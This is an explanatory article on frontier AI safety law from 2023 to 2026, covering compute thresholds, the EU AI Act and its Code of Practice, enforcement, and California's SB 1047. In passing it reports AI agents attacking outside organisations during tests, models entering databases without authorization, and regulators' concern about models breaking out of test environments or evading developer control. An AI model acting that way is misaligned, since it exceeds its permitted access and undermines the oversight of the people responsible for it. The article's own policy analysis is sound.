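# Frontier AI laws of 2023 to 2026: safety rules adopted before a catastrophe

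## Why safety law usually follows disaster, and what a frontier AI law regulates

Frontier AI laws are statutes and regulations that place safety duties on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write software and operate other programs for a user. Between 2023 and 2026, the European Union, South Korea, China and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) adopted rules for such models, though their requirements differ considerably. Lawmakers passed these rules before any AI catastrophe had happened. This is unusual for safety laws, because legislatures have mostly regulated a dangerous technology after it had killed many people.

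### Disaster first, law second

Like most safety laws, the American drug law of 1938 followed a disaster. A bill to replace the drug act of 1906 had sat in Congress for five years. In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a toxic relative of antifreeze. Nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the deaths at 105, while the FDA, the federal drug regulator, counts 107, most of them children. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new act on 25 June 1938. It required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

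Congress mostly knew the old law was bad before the deaths. According to FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but the bill was stuck. The deaths got it moving and also changed what was in it. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions to prevent a recurrence. The disaster thus gave legislators a reason to vote now and a specific defect to repair, both of which a legislature that acts early has to find somewhere else.

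An anticipatory rule is a binding safety rule that lawmakers adopt before the kind of disaster they want to prevent has happened. The US state laws define that kind of disaster unusually precisely. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law on this point, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out without human oversight a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault or theft if a person did it, or evades the control of its developer or user.

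"Before any catastrophe" is therefore a much weaker claim than "before any harm". By the time California legislated in September 2025, families had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of users, and criminals had used language models for fraud and extortion. More serious incidents followed in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's law, cites models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without authorization. None of these events came near fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage. There were plenty of warning signs, so a sceptic seems partly right to say that the laws were not so early. But a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is very different from an engineered epidemic, and it gives legislators little guidance on how to prevent an epidemic.

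### The cost of acting early and the cost of waiting

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still control it but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are plain, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this Collingridge's dilemma.

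Recent AI policy reports describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma." As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a government that responds too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while one that delays may leave society open to serious harm. Collingridge worried that a technology could become too entrenched to remove. The evidence dilemma adds the concern that a bad law could become entrenched too.

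California dealt with this problem by passing a first law that mainly produces evidence. Companies design and disclose their own risk practices, and government bodies get some power to check the companies' claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But collecting evidence about a danger does not reduce it, and much of the evidence comes from the regulated companies. Congress could go further in 1938 because it knew what had gone wrong (no toxicity test before sale) and could require the missing test. No comparable test yet exists that would settle whether a general-purpose AI model is safe.

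### What the law can attach to

A drug law regulates a product on sale, while an AI law could regulate the model itself, the company that builds it, its release, or a particular use, such as screening job applicants. Frontier AI laws combine these approaches.

The EU's AI Act ties its frontier duties to the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that these provisions cover "models" and not "systems" or AI in general, while other parts of the Act cover applications such as critical infrastructure or access to education. California's law also starts from the model, but then sorts companies by size. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model above the state's size threshold. It becomes a "large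 frontier developer", with heavier duties, if its annual revenue including affiliates also exceeds $500 million. Some duties apply when a company releases a new model, such as publishing a report on it, and others cover the company's internal use of the model.

Frontier AI laws start from the model because nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose tool in advance. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the current framework as an attempt to regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of objects. A rule about the application makes more sense for some harms, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, which depends mostly on how an employer sets the tool up.

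A law about dangerous objects needs a way to identify them, preferably before they cause harm. All the American frontier AI statutes and the EU's AI Act use the same measure to do this.

### Counting training compute

A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, which training adjusts. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform during training, regardless of how fast they perform them. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

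The standard estimate is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This takes two sets of calculations, each with about as many operations as the prediction, so it adds about four more. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains this arithmetic. It leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, because attention typically took under 10% of the total operations for the models in question.

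Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta reports the same figure. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and Llama's used nearly four times that many. The US states set their threshold at 10^26, and Llama's training used a little over a third of that. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold.

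For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should include only the active parameters, because the laws count operations that actually took place. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, does this. Its table lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, at 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

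A company can also estimate compute from how many chips it ran, for how long and how heavily it used them. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers must record the method they chose and notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold.

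### Why lawmakers chose it

Arithmetic is not dangerous in itself, and Heim and Koessler's case for counting the amount used in training is mostly practical. A company can estimate the number before training starts, when there is no model to test. Cloud providers can help verify it without seeing trade secrets. It is hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute while using the same methods generally gets a weaker model. It also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the chip time for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

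The link between compute and danger is much looser. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter for choosing which models regulators examine more closely, but should generally not determine which precautions a company must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, arguing against using a compute threshold to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead at all.

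### Where the count goes wrong

Training methods improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek would fall below California's compute threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Distillation makes the problem worse, because a small model trained on the outputs of a large one gains much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's legislature anticipated this, and the version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered distilled models if the compute for them cost more than $5 million (A&O Shearman, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, 2026). The March 2026 amendment aligned the thresholds with California's.

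In May 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore training done after the main run, partly because it usually used around 1% of the original compute. That advice now looks dated, because OpenAI later announced o1, a model whose results improved as the company scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). California did not follow the advice. Its law counts operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications", according to Davis Polk (2025). Later training is harder to regulate when a different company does it. In the EU, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Another company could therefore add 10^25 operations, equal to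 the EU's systemic-risk threshold, without being presumed the provider of a new model.

The most serious objection is that training compute leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, and models like o1 do better when they "think" for longer. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in answering compute is worth about a fivefold increase in training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual answering compute performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which is above every threshold in force. He adds that many methods plateau well before such multiples, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, like mathematics and programming. Adding answering compute to the threshold would not obviously help, since whether a model was covered would then depend on how somebody ran it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated*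 (2025) adds that it is unclear whose total a regulator should measure, because several parties can share the computation or store intermediate results for another AI agent to use later.

The thresholds still cover the largest developers. Ord was writing when reports suggested that companies were no longer gaining much from larger training runs, which might have kept the leading models below the thresholds. In Europe, however, the complaint has been more that the threshold will cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations within months, and France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to spare local firms. The thresholds seem weakest for smaller models that get their ability from a bigger one, and for specialised models such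 as ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 operations. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use its power to designate models below the threshold. California's definition has no comparable case-by-case route, but a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

### The measures in order

A law's date of adoption is a poor guide to when companies first face penalties. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025 but became enforceable only a year later. California moved faster. It enacted SB 53 at the end of September 2025 (Winshell, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025), and the law took effect three months later. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline, and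 Illinois's law also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| Measure | Adopted | In force | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 |
| EU, AI Act (duties for general-purpose models) | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | August 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026 | January 2026, with fines deferred for at least a year |
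| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | By October 2026 | 2027 | Not before 2027 |

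## The European Union's AI Act and its duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any duties for general-purpose models. Like a product-safety law, the draft regulated systems according to the use their seller intended. It banned a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and put most of its requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. The draft left out models that could write a contract, a poem or a computer virus, because their developers did not intend them for any one task.

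### How models got into the Act

The Commission proposes EU laws, but the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on the text. The Council noticed the gap first and spent part of 2022 working on provisions for "general purpose AI systems". It settled its position on 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk requirements should apply to such systems.

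Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. A new Article 28b covered "foundation models", large models that companies train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to involve independent experts, document the model and register it in an EU database. The article had no size threshold.

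Negotiators were working on a compromise with heavier duties for the largest models when France, Germany and Italy opposed it in November. In a joint paper, the three countries proposed regulating applications and leaving the models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. France and Germany each had a company to protect (Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha), and both were trying to catch up with American competitors.

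The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks over three days. All providers of general-purpose models would have documentation and copyright duties, but only those with the most capable models would have safety duties. The law kept codes as a way to comply, but the duties were now binding and backed by fines. Probably only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models had crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations by then. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

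ChatGPT gave legislators a reason to add new provisions to a bill already before them, as the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths had, though ChatGPT had caused nothing like those deaths. A separate law on models proposed in 2023 would probably have taken years longer.

### The dangers lawmakers named

The Act's articles define systemic risk only in general terms. The specific dangers appear in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles. Recitals guide how courts and regulators interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

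Recital 110 contains the Act's main list of systemic risks. It includes models that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and models that interfere with critical infrastructure. It also covers "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". Because the list also includes discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy, the EU's "systemic risk" is much broader than the American states' "catastrophic risk". It also has no minimum number of casualties.

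Lawmakers borrowed this list. The recital attributes it to "international approaches", and much of the wording closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments issued in October 2023, about six weeks before the deal. Parliament's Article 28b had named broad interests such as health and democracy, but not weapons or self-copying models. The borrowing helps explain how negotiators could agree on the dangers while they were still arguing over whether to regulate models at all.

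### Deciding which models carry systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, and recital 98 suggests a billion parameters as a rough sign of generality. The Commission's guidelines later replaced the parameter count with a measure of training compute. A model now qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 380 times that many operations.

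Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model has such capabilities. The count includes computation used for the main training run, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. As Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains, the Commission can amend the criteria through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the legislators gave it.

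The test and the presumption can diverge because the standard set by "the most advanced models" changes as models improve, while the 10^25 threshold is fixed until someone changes it. A model just above the threshold in 2026 may be well behind the frontier and still count as one with systemic risk.

Under Article 52, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it reaches the threshold. The provider must show that this is so, and submits its argument along with its notification to the Commission. The two-week deadline for notification can start before training ends, as soon as the provider learns that the model will reach the threshold.

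The Commission can designate models below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The criteria include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

### What every provider must do

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, and most of it concerns information. A provider must:

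- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

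The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises models. Under recital 108, it checks whether a copyright policy and a summary exist but does not review the training data work by work. The copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, because lawmakers did not want a company to gain an advantage in Europe by training its models in a country with weaker copyright rules.

Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if their developers publish the parameters and information about the architecture and use. The developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply if the developer charges for the model or if the model has systemic risk. Recital 112 supports watching open models early because a developer may find it much harder to fix a breach of the rules once anyone can download the model.

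### The extra duties for the most capable models

Article 55 sets out the safety duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Under Recital 115, this protection should cover theft and accidental leaks of the model.

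The article does not specify how much risk is too much, which tests a model must pass, or how many days "undue delay" allows. A company can release a model without seeking approval. The legislators left the details to technical standards that did not yet exist and, until they did, to a code of practice.

### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The Code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the model duties started to apply (Jackson, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, 2025).

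Companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but they must meet the AI Act's duties either way. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has to use "alternative adequate means" to show the Commission that it complies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

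Two of the chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, is relevant only to providers subject to Article 55, and it sets out that article's duties as a sequence of steps.

A company starts by writing a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and gives the AI Office a copy. It then identifies each model's risks. The company must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. It analyses each risk through model evaluations, scenarios of how harm could come about, and estimates of likelihood and severity. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found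 none.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its framework must define "risk tiers" in advance, in measurable terms and usually by capability. Suppose a company sets a cyber tier at the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, and commits to certain safeguards for any model at that tier. Its tests then show that a new model can complete most of the steps. Because users may later get more out of the model than the testers did, the company must allow a safety margin, and it may have to treat the model as though it had already reached the tier. If a risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company must add safeguards or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, and then assess it again.

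The company records the results and its reasons for going ahead in a model report. It normally sends the report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, although in some cases the full report can follow up to 15 working days later. The AI Office reads the report, but the company does not need its approval to release the model.

The Code also puts numbers on "undue delay". The deadline for a first report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

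| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A single death is enough to require a report, far below the casualty threshold in the American definition of catastrophic risk.

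### Who signed

Kroet (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused the whole Code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". TechInformed noted that the first list included no Chinese companies.

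xAI's choice is informative. The company complained of overreach on copyright but accepted the chapter on catastrophic dangers, which suggests that the safety duties were not the hardest part of the package to accept. Perhaps this is because several leading developers already had safety frameworks of their own and could adapt them, while a public summary of training data exposes them to lawsuits.

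### Training and internal use

It is unclear how far the duties apply before a company puts a model on the market. This became pressing in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during tests.

Several passages in the Act favour the companies. Recital 97 applies the duties "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market", and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market. Lawyers argue that this exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

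Other passages suggest that the duties can apply to a model that is not on the market. Article 55, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Recital 114 says that providers should evaluate a model before it first goes on the market, and recital 115 says that they should report serious incidents that its development causes. Even recital 97 exempts only ordinary models used purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) makes the same distinction.

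These passages fit together best if release triggers the duties, which then also cover development. A company that sells a model in Europe must have tested it beforehand and protected it while building it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support this reading, because they count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run. The Code goes further, committing signatories to lighter evaluations at set points during development. The research exemption in Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model goes on sale, so it is harder to invoke afterward.

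The Act's main gap concerns models that never reach the market. A developer could train a model, use it for months to write software or do AI research, and then release only a weaker successor. Recital 97 treats a model as marketed if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system "into service", a term that includes a company's own use. But the Act limits "into service" to use in the Union, and the leading American developers do most of their work elsewhere. The Commission could argue that the word "always" in recital 97 closes the gap, but a recital is weak support for a fine when the articles suggest the opposite.

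### From voluntary access to formal powers

The Commission depended on the companies' cooperation until it could enforce the duties, as became clear in spring 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its model Mythos had not led to a similar offer. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

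The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties, refusing access or giving false information. Companies with models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

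The Commission's most drastic power is to restrict, withdraw or recall AI models, which its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September 2026 it could do "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. This power goes well beyond disclosure, but it covers only models available in Europe, and a recall works badly against an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

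### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be more accurate because his firm represents model providers.

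One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other set, on copyright, went to companies that had not published proper training summaries. Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said about 10 companies were questioned on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Her numbers fit better with the total of just over 30 that Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) attributes to the Commission.

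The requests' legal force is less clear than the coverage suggested. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered and risks a fine only if it gives incorrect or misleading information. For models, however, Article 101 of the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so the title probably makes little difference.

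Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. Constantin cites a Euronews report, which her outlet had not verified, that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Among other things, the Office wanted to know whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on AI systems that help improve AI, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

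As of early December 2026, published accounts of the AI Office's work on models mentioned questions but no fines. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation. But *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, who expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

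Staffing is one constraint. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, with 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the office as already adding another 38 people, but Soares makes clear that this was a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Touzet advised concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models.

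American hostility also constrains enforcement. When the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different digital law, President Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the major companies subject to Article 55 are American, so any serious penalty for an unsafe model could cause a trade dispute.

### What the Omnibus changed

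The EU postponed much of the rest of the Act while the AI Office prepared to enforce the model rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's new powers took effect. According to its recitals, the EU delayed these parts because late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

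Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus gave companies until 2 December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements, or until 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product such as a machine. The Omnibus also softened a duty to train staff in using AI and extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. But it added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

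The duties for general-purpose models went ahead on the original schedule, and the AI Office based its August requests on the same Articles 53 and 55. The Office already supervised AI systems whose provider had also built the underlying model, and the Omnibus extended this to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. A recital calls on the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it provides no money for them.

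The EU began enforcing the model duties before the rules for high-risk uses, even though the high-risk rules had been the core of the 2021 proposal and the model duties were a late and disputed addition. One reason is probably that the high-risk rules depended on unfinished standards and on authorities in 27 countries. The model duties needed one office in Brussels, and the Code could stand in for the missing standards.

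### Too much burden, or too little

In July 2025 more than 45 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, also objected to the model duties and asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. According to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025), they called the rules for powerful models a threat to innovation and argued that the still unpublished Code went beyond the law. Regnier replied that there was no grace period and no pause.

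The better reply is that the safety duties apply to very few companies. A start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model has no duties under Article 55, and most European developers were well below 10^25 operations when the law passed. Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs signed the letter and then the Code, so they evidently found it tolerable. This reply will weaken if tens of models pass the threshold, as Bertuzzi reported was likely in 2026. The Commission could then raise the threshold or accept more rebuttals, and either would be easier than suspending the duties for everyone.

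The opposite complaint is that the Code lets companies set their own limits. A developer chooses the risk tiers, writes the acceptance criteria and largely judges whether its model meets them. Under commercial pressure, it could define a tier so that its next model falls just below it. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes a press release in which Virkkunen praised the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", a description that critics could cite to support this complaint.

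In the Code's defence, nobody in 2024 had an accepted figure for the tolerable risk of a biological attack, or a test to measure that risk, so a limit written into the law would have been partly guesswork. The Code at least makes companies commit to measurable criteria in advance and explain them to a regulator. Companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but the Commission can still decide that their limits are too loose to satisfy the article.

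I find this defence persuasive only to the extent that the AI Office can evaluate models itself.

Virkkunen has acknowledged that the models are increasingly difficult to assess because they have become so advanced. She said the Office's requests for information came with guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The Commission is also building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

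## California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, and the expert report that followed

The EU lets developers propose how much risk is acceptable and reserves the right to disagree. In 2024 California's legislature tried to set a limit in the law itself. SB 1047 would have banned companies from releasing a large AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

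No disaster prompted the bill. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, got the idea at San Francisco "A.I. salons", where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future, according to a New York Times account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Three advocacy groups (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) sponsored the bill and supplied many of the specifics. They could build on promises the leading companies had already made to test their models for dangerous abilities. Aguirre (2024), who directs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, described the bill as simply holding the largest companies to those promises.

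### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model would have been responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute figures every year, but it could have adjusted the dollar figures only for inflation.

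The cost test was fixed, so it would have mattered more each year as computing became cheaper. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler estimated, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered. If prices had fallen tenfold, the minimum would have risen to about 1.4 × 10^27, regardless of how the agency judged the models below it.

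SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse and to write a "safety and security protocol", similar to the safety frameworks in later laws. The protocol would have had to describe tests for dangerous abilities in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. Developers would have published a redacted copy and shown the full version to the state attorney general on request.

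The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, and to describe in its protocol when it would do so. This did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so the bill did not put the kill switch into open models that some critics feared. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to be able to cut customers off and to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model.

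The strictest provision applied after training. A developer could not release a covered model, or use it for anything except training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
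- the same level of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

SB 1047's prohibition covered internal use, so a developer could not have avoided it by keeping its best model in-house, as may be possible under the EU's AI Act.

The bill did not define "unreasonable", and no official had to approve a release. The developer would have decided first what counted as unreasonable. The attorney general could then have sued, and a court would have considered whether the developer took reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The June 2024 version came closer to requiring a licence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024),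 from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill instead required an independent audit every year from 2026 and made the developer publish the auditor's report with only limited redactions.

Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. They applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. The bill also allowed damages, including punitive damages.

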